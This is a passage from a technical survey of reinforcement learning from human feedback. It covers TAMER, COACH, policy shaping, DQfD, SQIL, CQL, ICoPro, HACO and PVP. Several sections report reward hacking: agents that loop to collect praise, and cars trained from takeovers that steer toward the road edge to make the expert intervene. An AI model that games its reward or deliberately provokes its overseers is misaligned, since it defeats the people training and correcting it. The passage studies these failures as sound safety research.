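The circuits are harmful because the agent stops receiving praise once it reaches the goal. If entering cell 4 returned the agent to cell 1 and learning continued, walking right would earn 1 at every step forever. That is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, far more than the agent could earn by shuttling. Knox and Stone made the same change to their grid, and the group with a discount factor of 0.99 then did at least as well as the others.

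The follow-up tests are the best evidence for reading praise as a reward. Agents that had learned the task started from each of ten cells off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 such agents with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found a way round it, but no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. The far-sighted agents had evidently learned something about where the goal was, as well as which moves the trainer liked.

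The experiment depended on a small grid, however, because the computer recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step. In a large task, an agent mostly updates states near its current position. When the researchers restricted updates in that way, the average time to first reach the goal rose from 93 steps to 272. The agent tended to stay where it was because it had received praise in the cells it knew, while unvisited cells still had a value of zero. For practical use, Knox and Stone recommended agents that don't look ahead. The trainer then has to supply all the foresight, which some later safety methods do deliberately.

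At a discount factor of 0, reward and value are equal. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) can therefore describe TAMER as reward shaping for a short-sighted learner, while Knox and Stone call the learned function an action-value function. The two descriptions lead to different behaviour only when the agent adds up praise over time.

### Do people mean their praise as a reward?

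Positive circuits might only show that people are careless with numbers. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people intend praise as a reward for the learner to maximise or as a message about what to do.

Participants had to teach a virtual dog on a nine-tile grid to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves by 24 different dogs, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding and praise to a few treats (+1). Thirty-six of them gave feedback that would reward a dog for repeatedly walking around at least one loop. To count longer loops, the researchers used each person's own opinion of whether a dog would accept, say, two scoldings to get three praises. One six-step loop, through the garden and back to the start,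 had an average net reward of 1.20.

A shock seems more like an incentive and praise more like a message, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people and two new scales, one with only physical rewards and punishments and the other with only words. The choice of scale made almost no difference. Feedback from 36 of 40 people on the first scale contained loops, as did feedback from 35 of 40 on the second.

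People who rate isolated moves never see a dog exploit their praise, so in a later experiment 180 people taught dogs that learned from their feedback over ten simulated days. Some dogs maximised reward, while the others treated each signal as evidence and used Bayesian inference to work out which behaviour the teacher probably wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The reward maximisers walked back and forth on the path, collecting praise.

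All the reward maximisers learned the task from simulated teachers that punished steps backwards or into the garden and gave a large reward for reaching the house. The human teachers, however, gave the exploiting dogs no less praise for intermediate steps than they gave the others. Two further versions, one in which the dogs made no random moves and one with virtual children in place of dogs, produced the same difference between learners.

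These results are strong evidence against treating human praise as a reward, at least in tasks with several steps. Their support for treating it as a message is less clear, because people don't all send the same message. In the first experiment, feedback from 15 people fitted a pattern of praise for correct moves and blame for wrong ones. Another 16 praised almost any step onto a path tile, including steps backwards. TAMER would learn from such a trainer that going back along the path is about as good as going forward.

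### Policy shaping: counting approvals as evidence

In 2013 Shane Griffith and colleagues had already built a learner that treats feedback as evidence, under the name policy shaping. It assumes that the trainer judges an action correctly with probability C, and it counts the approvals minus the disapprovals that the action has received in a given state. If that difference is Δ, the probability that the action is right is

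P(right) = C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

If a trainer is right 90% of the time, one approval gives a probability of 0.9 that the action is correct. Two net approvals give 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. An approval and a disapproval cancel out, which returns the probability to 0.5.

If the environment also provides a reward, the agent learns from it separately, then multiplies the action probabilities from the reward by those from the feedback. Suppose experience in cell 2 has misled the agent into choosing left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Two net approvals for moving right change the weights to 0.7 × 0.012 for left and 0.3 × 0.988 for right, so after rescaling the agent moves right 97% of the time. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), which uses policy shaping as one of its two methods, cites earlier findings that critique works more efficiently as information about the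 policy than as a reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a related system, DQN-TAMER, which takes a weighted average of the policies of a TAMER agent and an ordinary reward learner.

Feedback can't trap the agent in a positive circuit here, because approvals only change a probability and the agent gains nothing by collecting more of them. But the method needs a good estimate of C. If the designer assumes 0.9 but the trainer is right only 60% of the time, two net approvals give a probability of 0.988 when it should be 0.69. The formula also treats mistakes as independent. A trainer who has misunderstood the task will repeatedly approve the same wrong action, and the agent will become more certain each time.

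### COACH: feedback that depends on the learner

Trainers also change their standards as the learner improves. Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog whose progress the researchers had programmed in advance, with seven days of perfect behaviour near the end. Trainers reduced their rewards for correct steps before the last one by about 0.05 a day, to roughly 0.4 out of a possible 1.

In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues reported that whether people praise or blame an action depends partly on the learner's current policy. A trainer can praise mediocre behaviour after watching something worse, and blame the same behaviour after watching something better. TAMER's regression would then mix judgments made by different standards. Knox and Stone had expected trainers to raise their standards and gave recent signals more weight, but this can also make an agent forget earlier lessons.

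MacGlashan and colleagues proposed to read feedback as the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer in the place of the critic:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy π, α is the step size, f is the trainer's feedback, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in θ that makes the action more likely. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the temporal-difference error estimates the advantage, and COACH replaces this error with f. If f equals the advantage on average, COACH therefore has the usual guarantee that the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

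The corridor shows how an ideal trainer's feedback would change. Suppose the true reward is again 1 at the exit, so in cell 2 going right is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 0.729.

| How often the agent goes right | Average value in cell 2 | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.815 | 0.086 | −0.086 |
| 90% | 0.883 | 0.017 | −0.154 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |

As the agent learns, the trainer gradually stops praising correct actions and blames mistakes more strongly. When the trainer stops giving feedback altogether, the feedback f is zero and the policy does not change.

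Human trainers follow this pattern only in part. After a week of perfect behaviour the advantage of a correct step is zero, but the people in Ho and colleagues' experiment were still giving about 0.4. COACH can still learn from such feedback. If the trainer keeps giving 1 for right and −0.5 for left, every signal pushes the policy towards the exit, and the algorithm never adds one step's praise to the next. Praising steps in both directions is more of a problem. If the trainer gives 1 for right and 0.5 for left, each step left makes the next one more likely, and only the average over many steps favours going right.

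MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours, some of which combined earlier lessons. TAMER failed to teach the combined behaviours. The demonstrations show that COACH can work on a real robot, but they can't establish how close most people's feedback comes to a true advantage.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The same question arises when people compare two clips of behaviour instead of judging single actions. The usual method learns a function g for single steps and assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total:

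P(first clip preferred) = logistic( Σ g over the first clip − Σ g over the second clip )

The logistic function turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Designers normally take g to be the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, doubt that people choose this way. Suppose one clip shows a step from cell 1 to cell 2 and another shows the reverse. Neither step earns any reward, so under the usual model, people should be indifferent. Most people would surely prefer the step towards the exit.

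Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge how far each step falls short of the best available action. The negative of that shortfall is the optimal advantage, which is measured against the best policy rather than the current one. If people choose this way, the usual method learns the optimal advantage, and its designers then train an agent on it as though it were a reward.

The mistake is harmless if the function is learned perfectly. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative one. An agent that adds up these advantages can get at most zero, which it does by always taking the best action, whatever the discount factor. In the corridor, every step left has a negative advantage, so every loop has a negative total. Potential-based shaping gives the same rewards when the potential equals the true value of each state. The agent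 learns quickly from these rewards, although it could have skipped that training and picked the action with the highest g.

Errors in the learned function can mislead the agent. Comparisons between clips with the same number of steps can't determine a constant added to every value of g, because it changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted choice the same. Suppose the learned values in the corridor are all 0.2 too high. A step right then gives 0.2 instead of 0, and a step left from cell 2 gives 0.029 instead of −0.171. At a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the exit is worth 0.542 and shuttling between cells 1 and 2 is worth 1.19. Any constant above about 0.11 keeps the agent in the corridor, again through a positive circuit but this time without an overgenerous trainer.

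A constant that is too low makes the agent end the episode as soon as it can. This does no harm in the corridor, but an agent meant to keep a pole balanced would let it fall. An agent that always takes the action with the highest g avoids both errors, because adding a constant doesn't change which action that is.

Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of g in 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in only 75 of them, and in 73 of those the difference matched what the loops' totals would lead one to expect. The agent that treated g as a reward avoided ending the episode if some loop had a positive total, and sought to end it if every loop had a negative total. The researchers could reduce the error by letting clips run past the end of an episode and fixing the reward there at zero, which gives the scale a reference point. This brought the highest value in each state closer to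 zero, but not to zero.

So the mistake usually did little harm in these tests, but the tests were narrow. A program generated all the preferences, following the advantage model exactly. The evidence that people choose this way comes from a 2022 study by several of the same researchers, who accept that the model doesn't describe everyone.

People compare single replies from a language model, and the training methods that Knox and colleagues examined then treat each reply as a complete task, even when it belongs to a longer conversation. This amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. Ignoring the rest of the conversation needs a justification if the learned function is a reward, but it makes sense if the function is an optimal advantage, because the highest-scoring reply is then the best one for the whole conversation. If a developer later adds the scores up over several turns, however,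 an arbitrary constant in them could favour prolonging the conversation or cutting it short.

In 2025 Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's answers to fit the model. They showed people the quantities a model assumes they use, trained them to follow a particular model, or reworded the question. All three had significant effects. So what a preference measures depends partly on how the researcher asks for it, and a designer can choose a question and an algorithm that match each other.

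## Fitting deep value functions to a few demonstrations and corrections (from 2017)

A small table of values is enough for a four-cell corridor, and correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged, but a video game has far too many possible screens for a table. In 2015, DeepMind researchers described the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of every joystick move from the screen image. It learned to play many Atari games, but only after more than 200 million frames. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) tried to shorten this training with recordings of a human player.

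The network computes all its values from one shared set of weights, so fitting one label also changes its estimates for other screens and actions, including those with no data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that actions missing from the data could get higher values during training than the recorded actions, even with a million recorded steps.

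### How small errors grow

Some overestimation occurs even when the agent has tried every action. The Q-learning target includes the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 5.154.

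Bootstrapping passes this excess back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate one step earlier is 0.99 × 0.154 = 0.152 too high. If the agent has ten equally good actions there too, with new errors, the maximum adds another 0.154, and the estimate one step before that is 0.99 × (0.152 + 0.154) = 0.303 too high. In a task that continues like this, the excess b grows until another step no longer changes it:

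b = 0.99 (b + 0.154), so b ≈ 15

An error of 0.1 has become an overestimate about 150 times as large. This is an extreme case, because few tasks offer ten equally good actions at every step and training averages out some of the noise. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reported substantial overestimation by DQN in some Atari games, and showed that inaccurate estimates can cause overestimation whatever the source of the error.

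If every value were 15 too high, the agent would still make the same choices. The harm comes from uneven errors, which can make a state with ten uncertain options look better than an equally good state with one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the upward bias to using the same values both to choose the best action and to score it. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to score it. If their errors are independent, the chosen action's score is right on average. The version for deep networks takes one set from an older copy of the same network, so the errors are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this version as only partly reducing the bias.

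Two sets of estimates help much less with actions missing from the data. Recordings of a careful driver contain no sharp turns at high speed, so the network's value for such a turn is a guess. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. If the guess is high, bootstrapping also raises the values of recorded actions that lead to states where the turn is possible. In a table, discounting would shrink this effect with each step back, but in a network, raising one estimate can also raise the estimate in its own target, so the values can grow without limit.

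Kumar and colleagues measured this on recordings of a simulated hopping robot. A common precaution is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates. On one dataset, the lowest of two estimates was still 26 trillion above the policy's actual return, and the lowest of 20 was 885,000 above it. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on recordings of a single program playing Atari games, and those that did not account for extrapolation error did poorly.

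### The margin loss

To deal with the actions that the expert never took, Hester and colleagues added a term to the training loss for every demonstrated step:

J = max over a [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, and l is the margin, which is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero once the value of the expert's action exceeds that of every other action by at least 0.8. Until then, training raises the value of the expert's action and lowers that of the highest-valued other action.

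Suppose an expert moves right from cell 2 of the corridor. The network's value is 0.9 for moving right and 1.2 for moving left, which nobody has tried. With a margin of 0.8, the loss is (1.2 + 0.8) − 0.9 = 1.1. The reward at the exit holds the value of moving right at 0.9, so the value of moving left must fall to 0.1 or lower to bring the loss to zero, although its true value is 0.729. The margin has replaced a dangerous overestimate with an underestimate that is unrelated to where the action leads.

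Their method, DQfD, first trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. The margin loss makes the agent copy the expert, while one-step and ten-step temporal-difference updates make the values of successive states consistent. The agent then plays on its own and learns from the game's reward. During this phase, the margin loss still applies only to the human's steps.

A person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a strong DQN agent without demonstrations in 41 of the games, and the DQN agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, which it could do because it also learned from the game's own reward. A network trained only to copy the human scored below the human in every game. When the researchers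 removed the margin loss in two games, DQfD started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

The maximum in the loss picks out only one rival action at a time, so when there are many actions, many other values can stay too high. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that lowers the values of all actions within the margin at once and did considerably better at building structures from blocks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the original loss in an agent whose reward was itself learned from human feedback.

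### SQIL: a reward made from demonstrations

Without a reward, the simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action. If a driving agent trained this way drifts onto the grass, it has no demonstrations of how to get back. Its network may give arbitrary values there, because cloning does not account for where actions lead.

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step in the demonstrations and 0 for every step it takes itself. Each training batch is half demonstration steps and half the agent's own. Bootstrapping then gives higher values to actions that lead back towards demonstrated states, so the agent has an incentive to return to them when it strays.

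They tested this in a racing game by starting the car at right angles to the track, a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. SQIL averaged 375 points, compared with −45 for cloning and 480 for the expert. From the usual starting position, SQIL and cloning both scored about 700. In a moon-landing game with a new starting position, SQIL succeeded in 89% of episodes and cloning in 7%. Without the agent's own experience, SQIL's success rate fell to 12%, and with a discount factor of 0 it fell to 41%. These results come from three to five runs per method, but the differences are large.

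Rewarding each demonstrated step seems likely to create the positive circuits that trapped agents trained with praise. If every step right in the corridor earns 1, walking from cell 1 to the exit is worth 2.71, but shuttling between cells 1 and 2 forever is worth 5.26. SQIL partly guards against this by adding the agent's own steps to the data with a reward of 0. Suppose the demonstration contains one step right from each cell, and the agent only shuttles. The average reward for moving right from cell 1 then falls to 0.4, so turning back from cell 2 is worth about 1.9, the same as walking from there to the exit.

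The same mechanism penalises an agent that has learned the task, since its correct steps also earn 0. The balanced batches keep the average reward for such a step at or above one half. Reddy and colleagues advise stopping once the training error has settled. They did not prove that SQIL reproduces the expert's behaviour, even with unlimited demonstrations.

### Conservative Q-learning: lowering what the data do not support

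SQIL corrects its values by acting, which may be too dangerous for a car or impossible when only recordings exist. Kumar and colleagues designed conservative Q-learning (CQL) for fixed recordings that include rewards. It adds a penalty to the usual temporal-difference loss:

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ]

The first term sums over all actions and acts as a smooth maximum, a_data is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training lowers high values and raises the value of the recorded action. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the temporal-difference loss holds the values of recorded actions in place, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of other actions. HACO, a later method for learning from takeovers, uses this loss without any reward.

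Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the agent's policy is no higher than its true value. The proof covers value functions stored as tables and some simple networks, but not deep networks in general. In tests on three sets of recordings of the hopping robot, the estimates were 7 to 43 below the true values.

The less often an action appears in the data, the further its value falls. In a version covered by the proof, a policy that always takes an action whose frequency in the data is p loses α(1/p − 1) in that state, plus the discounted penalties of later states. Suppose the recordings show nine moves right from cell 2 for every move left, and α is 0.1. The penalty in cell 2 is then 0.011 for always moving right and 0.9 for always moving left. The penalty for moving left would be just as large if it were a shortcut that the expert seldom used.

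CQL is thus safest when good behaviour is common in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert recordings with random ones and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. Human demonstrations with a 24-joint robot hand were also difficult to learn from. The version of CQL with the penalty above beat cloning on all four tasks with human data, but it scored below 10 on three of them, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. It scored 37.5 at turning a pen, compared with 34.4 for cloning, and 9.9 at opening a door, compared with 0.5 for cloning.

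### ICoPro: combining an imperfect reward with imperfect corrections

DQfD and CQL both assume the reward is right. Zhaohui Jiang and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*. Their method, ICoPro, learns from a rough proxy reward and a labeller who occasionally names a better action, and either may be wrong. They hoped the two would usually be wrong in different situations, so that each could correct the other.

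ICoPro repeats three phases. In the first, the agent acts for a while, typically 5,000 steps in an Atari game or 1,000 on a simulated highway. The labeller then looks at a few short clips (25 steps in Atari, 10 on the highway) and may correct one step in each.

The second phase trains the network only on the labels, applying the margin loss to every correction so far until the highest-valued action matches the labeller's choice in 98% of the labelled states. The margin is only 0.05 because a larger one would distort the values more. One step rarely makes much difference to the final result, and in the corridor the true values of right and left differ by only 0.081 to 0.19.

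In the third phase, temporal-difference updates with the proxy reward spread the corrected values to other states. Training still includes the margin loss so that the network continues to fit the labels. ICoPro also applies this loss to unlabelled states, treating the action chosen by an older copy of the network as correct. These pseudo-labels require no human effort and keep the policy from changing too abruptly, but they contain no new information from the labeller and could reinforce a mistake.

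The researchers tested ICoPro on ten Atari games and on highway driving among 40 other vehicles. The labeller was usually another trained program. In each clip, it corrected the agent's action that fell furthest below the best available one according to its own value function, which a person could not do so precisely. Labels covered at most about 1% of the agent's steps, with 1,500 labels for 150,000 steps on the highway and between 500 and 16,000 labels in most of the Atari games.

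These are the average scores in seven of the games with the larger number of labels. "Labels alone" means cloning the corrections that ICoPro had collected.

| Game | Labeller | Proxy reward alone | Labels alone | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 758 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 21 | 62 |
| Battlezone | 24,485 | 17,058 | 16,020 | 20,030 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 |
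| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 2,877 | 3,188 |

The combination did better than either source alone in six games and tied with cloning in Alien. In all seven games, ICoPro also scored higher than a version of DQfD adapted to the same labels. Removing the label-only phase cut its score in Hero to 8,398, and removing the pseudo-labels cut it to 17,805. With fewer labels, these components helped less consistently, and in Battlezone the version without the label-only phase did slightly better than the full method.

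The Atari results are weaker evidence about wrong rewards than they seem. The proxy reward counts only whether the agent gained or lost points, so in Hero, rescuing a miner for 1,000 points is worth no more than shooting a creature for 50. But the labeller was trained on the same proxy reward for more steps, so its corrections mainly passed on the results of longer training and could hardly show the agent what the proxy had left out.

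The highway is a better test because the labeller had learned from one reward while the agents used five different ones. One gave a large reward for speed, and the sparsest only penalised crashes. With ICoPro, the agents came close to the labeller's driving under all five, while results with the proxy reward alone were unstable and often poor.

The researchers also tested ICoPro with random errors in the corrections. It performed well when up to a quarter of them were random, and when half were random it could still do significantly better than the labeller. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a labeller that scored about −15 produced agents that scored above 10. However, more labels from a poor labeller sometimes made the agent worse. Each training update draws as many labels as ordinary steps, even though labels are much rarer, so a wrong label probably has a strong effect in the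 state it applies to.

The tests with people, which each used fewer than 500 labels, came closest to the problem ICoPro is meant to solve. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that can rescue divers, but the proxy reward ignores rescues. The agent trained with human corrections rescued 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 1.9 for the agent trained with a simulated labeller and 2.1 for one that only cloned the human labels. In Pong, the agent trained with human corrections scored 7.8, and the cloning agent scored −11.3.

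On the highway, where the instructions asked for speed without crashes, the proxy reward only penalised crashes. The ICoPro agent drove at an average speed of 29, close to the maximum of 30, and crashed in 22% of episodes. An agent that cloned the same labels drove slightly slower and crashed in 41%. ICoPro made better use of the corrections, but its car still crashed about twice as often as the more cautious simulated labeller. Jiang and colleagues left open which kinds of error in the corrections and the proxy reward can safely be combined.

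### An ordering without a scale

According to *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020), the margin loss is lowest when the value of the expert's action exceeds that of every other action by at least the margin. This guarantees an ordering of the actions in labelled states but doesn't determine how much return any of them will bring. In cell 2, values of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy a margin of 0.8, and so do 50.9 and 50.1.

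This freedom is useful when a reward can set the scale. Jiang and colleagues also adapted the takeover method of Peng and colleagues, which pulls the value of the expert's action towards 1 and the value of the action it replaced towards −1. The adapted method scored 8 in Boxing, or 13 with the proxy reward added. Jiang and colleagues attribute these poor results to the fixed values, which can't adapt to different rewards.

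SQIL and CQL set a scale for their values, but it differs from the true scale. SQIL's values depend on an arbitrary reward of 1 per demonstrated step, and CQL lowers an action's value according to how rare the action is. Either method can still produce a good policy, and theorists have bounded how much return a policy can lose from a given error in the values.

A wrong scale misleads the agent when it compares actions that lead to different states. Suppose the expert has labelled only cell 2, and the network gives 50.9 to moving right there. Bootstrapping then gives moving left from cell 3 a value of 0.9 × 50.9 = 45.8, while stepping through the exit is worth 1. The agent turns back, even though its only label is correct and its values in cell 2 are in the right order. Practice with a reward at the exit would lower the 50.9 to 0.9, but without a reward, the designer has to fix the scale another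 way.

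## Proxy values learned from takeovers, without any reward (from 2021)

Driving has no score like an Atari game's, so the scale of a car's value function must come from another source. Between 2021 and 2025, Zhenghao Peng, Bolei Zhou and their colleagues in Hong Kong and Los Angeles developed methods in which a car learns from an expert's takeovers. All but the first trained the agent without any reward.

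The main test environment for these methods was MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads with traffic, cones and other obstacles. The agent trains under supervision on one set of roads and then drives alone on another. Its success rate is the share of test episodes in which it reaches the destination. Some agents drove well after less than an hour of supervision, but others learned to steer off the road because doing so made the expert take over.

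### A driving instructor that the agent could exploit

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used a trained program as the expert. At every step, the program calculated the probability that it would choose the agent's action, and took over if that probability fell below a threshold. The agent also received a reward from the simulator for progress along the road, plus 20 for reaching the destination.

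The agent still earned reward while the expert drove, so it could do well in training by making the expert drive all the time. To prevent this, the researchers set a limit on takeovers per episode and added a penalty whose weight rose when the agent exceeded the limit. With the penalty, the agent succeeded in 85% of test episodes, about as often as the expert. Without it, takeovers became extremely frequent, the agent learned to drive straight at the road boundary, and its success rate was 0% in all five training runs.

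Removing the simulator's reward did much less damage. The agent still succeeded in 79% of test episodes, with takeovers as its only guidance. This suggested that a person could train a car without anyone writing a reward function.

### HACO: values from a person's takeovers

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) introduced HACO, which replaced the program with a human expert and dropped the reward. The expert sits at a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over. During a takeover the agent still proposes actions, but the car carries out the expert's. At each takeover step, the computer records both the agent's action a_n and the expert's action a_h for the same state.

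HACO learns a proxy value function from these pairs by minimising

I · [ Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h) ]

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Training therefore raises the value of the expert's action and lowers that of the agent's. This is a form of the penalty in conservative Q-learning. It is an ordinal loss, which means that it expresses only which action is better. The margin loss stops once the expert's action is far enough ahead, but this loss keeps rewarding a wider gap.

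A second loss spreads the values to other steps. It pulls the value of the action that the car carried out towards a target:

y = γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

This is ordinary bootstrapping without the reward. Without the term containing α, a value of zero for every action would satisfy it, so all information about good driving has to come from the takeovers. The α term is an entropy bonus, which favours policies that vary their actions. Li and colleagues added it because values can spread back only through states the agent visits, and an agent that always does the same thing visits few states.

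The last part of HACO is a cost for causing a takeover:

C = 1 − cosine of the angle between a_n and a_h

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. If the agent accelerates straight ahead while the expert brakes, the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If both accelerate straight ahead, the cost is 0, even if one presses the pedal much harder. HACO applies this cost only on the first step of a takeover. A separate value function, Q_int, learns the discounted sum of future costs by bootstrapping, and the actor maximises Q − Q_int plus the entropy bonus.

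Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the expert drove for about 8,300 of those steps. The table compares the result with other methods. SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, trained here with a reward that included a penalty for crashes. HG-DAgger and IWR imitate the expert's takeovers, and IWR gives them extra weight.

| Method | Training data | Crashes in training | Test success |
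|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 steps | 30 | 83% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 steps | 2,768 | 82% |
| PPO | 1,000,000 steps | 24,340 | 69% |
| IWR | 50,000 steps | 77 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 steps | 38 | 4% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 36,000 recorded steps | – | 11% |
| Behavioural cloning | 36,000 recorded steps | – | 1% |

SAC eventually drove about as well, but it needed 33 times as many steps and crashed about 90 times as often during training. Li and colleagues trained HACO three times, with one person supervising each run, but ran IWR and HG-DAgger only once. In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO needed 8,000 steps to match a PPO agent trained for 500,000, though both reached the destination in only 35% of test episodes.

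HACO's cars also drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. An expert who rescues a car usually brakes first, so the takeovers contained a lot of braking, and the agent learned braking as part of good driving.

### Driving to the edge, or not driving at all

When Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost, the agent again drove straight at the road boundary, and it completed none of its test episodes. The proxy value function describes how well things go when the agent and the expert share control of the car. During training, the expert took over near the boundary and demonstrated a good action, which received a high value. Bootstrapping passed that value back to the steering that had brought the car there. In the test, no expert could take over, so the car left the road.

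An illustrative calculation shows why steering to the edge is attractive. It uses a discount factor of 0.9 and gives the expert's action a value of 1 in every state where the expert has demonstrated one. The car reaches such a state in five steps if it stays on the road, at a bend it can now take without help, but in only one step if it steers to the edge, where the expert takes over.

| Choice | Proxy value | Discounted takeover cost | Total |
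|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the road | 0.9⁵ × 1 = 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Steer to the edge, no cost | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Steer to the edge, cost of 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 |

Without a cost, the edge is the better choice. A cost of 1 cancels its value completely, and any cost above 0.34 would keep the car on the road. The ordinal loss can't keep it there alone, because it lowers the value of the action the agent proposed when the expert took over, and the car had steered towards the edge one step earlier.

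A takeover cost can also do harm. When Li and colleagues set it to a constant 1 per takeover instead of using the cosine, the agent never left its starting point and also scored 0%.

They attribute this to late human reactions. An expert needs a moment to notice a mistake and press the paddle, and by then the agent may already be correcting itself. If the car has drifted right and the agent is steering back left when the expert takes over, the constant cost penalises steering left. The cosine cost is close to zero here because the expert also steers left. With a constant cost, almost any driving could bring a penalty for a correct action, which may be why standing still came out best.

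But the cosine cost can be too low. If the agent in the example proposes nearly the same steering as the expert once it reaches the edge, the cost might be only 0.1. Steering to the edge is then worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, more than staying on the road.

Li and colleagues ran each of these two tests once. The provoked takeovers are better established, because the same behaviour had also appeared in all five runs that used the program as the expert. The car that never moved was observed only once, and the explanation for it is plausible but untested.

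HACO's success rate also fell, to 39.7%, when the expert took over less often and drove for longer each time. This result again comes from one run. Frequent short takeovers give the agent more information about where its own driving goes wrong.

### PVP: labels of +1 and −1

Peng and colleagues describe three problems with HACO that they wanted to fix in their next method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP). The cars jittered, they forgot what they had learned, and they had trouble with manoeuvres that are rare but essential. PVP has no takeover cost and no entropy bonus. It gives the expert's action a value of +1 and the agent's replaced action a value of −1, then spreads these labels by bootstrapping:

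J = [ Q(s, a_h) − 1 ]² + [ Q(s, a_n) + 1 ]² + [ Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′) ]²

The first two terms apply only to takeover steps. The last applies to every step, whoever was driving, and a is the action that the car carried out. Multiplying out the first two terms gives

2 [ Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h) ] + Q(s, a_n)² + Q(s, a_h)² + 2

The bracketed term is HACO's ordinal loss. The two squared terms are new. They keep the values from growing without limit and so set their scale, which the ordinal loss does not determine.

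In the corridor, an expert who takes over in cell 2 as the agent tries to move left would label moving right +1 and moving left −1. Bootstrapping then gives moving right from cell 1 a value of 0.9. Leaving from cell 3 is worth 0 because there is no reward at the exit, but turning back towards cell 2 is worth 0.9. The agent therefore turns back until the expert takes over in cell 3 too and labels the actions there. Even when the labels and their scale are sensible, they can still mislead an agent in states the expert hasn't labelled, and PVP relies on the expert being present to correct it.

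PVP's labels are values rather than rewards, which limits how much an agent can gain by provoking a takeover. Peng and colleagues had first tried a reward of +1 per expert step. With that reward and a discount factor of 0.9, a 20-step rescue would bring a return of 8.8, and the steering that provokes it would be worth 7.9. An agent that drives perfectly would earn 0 because it never needs a rescue. With PVP's labels, every expert action has a value of about 1 however long the rescue lasts, and the step that provokes the rescue is worth at most 0.9.

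That is still more than the 0.59 for staying on the road in the earlier example, so PVP's loss does not rule out provoked takeovers. Peng and colleagues rely on the −1 labels to discourage them. A neural network will tend to generalize a −1 label to similar steering in similar states, which may include the step before the takeover, but this is not guaranteed. In their experiments, the agents needed less help as training went on.

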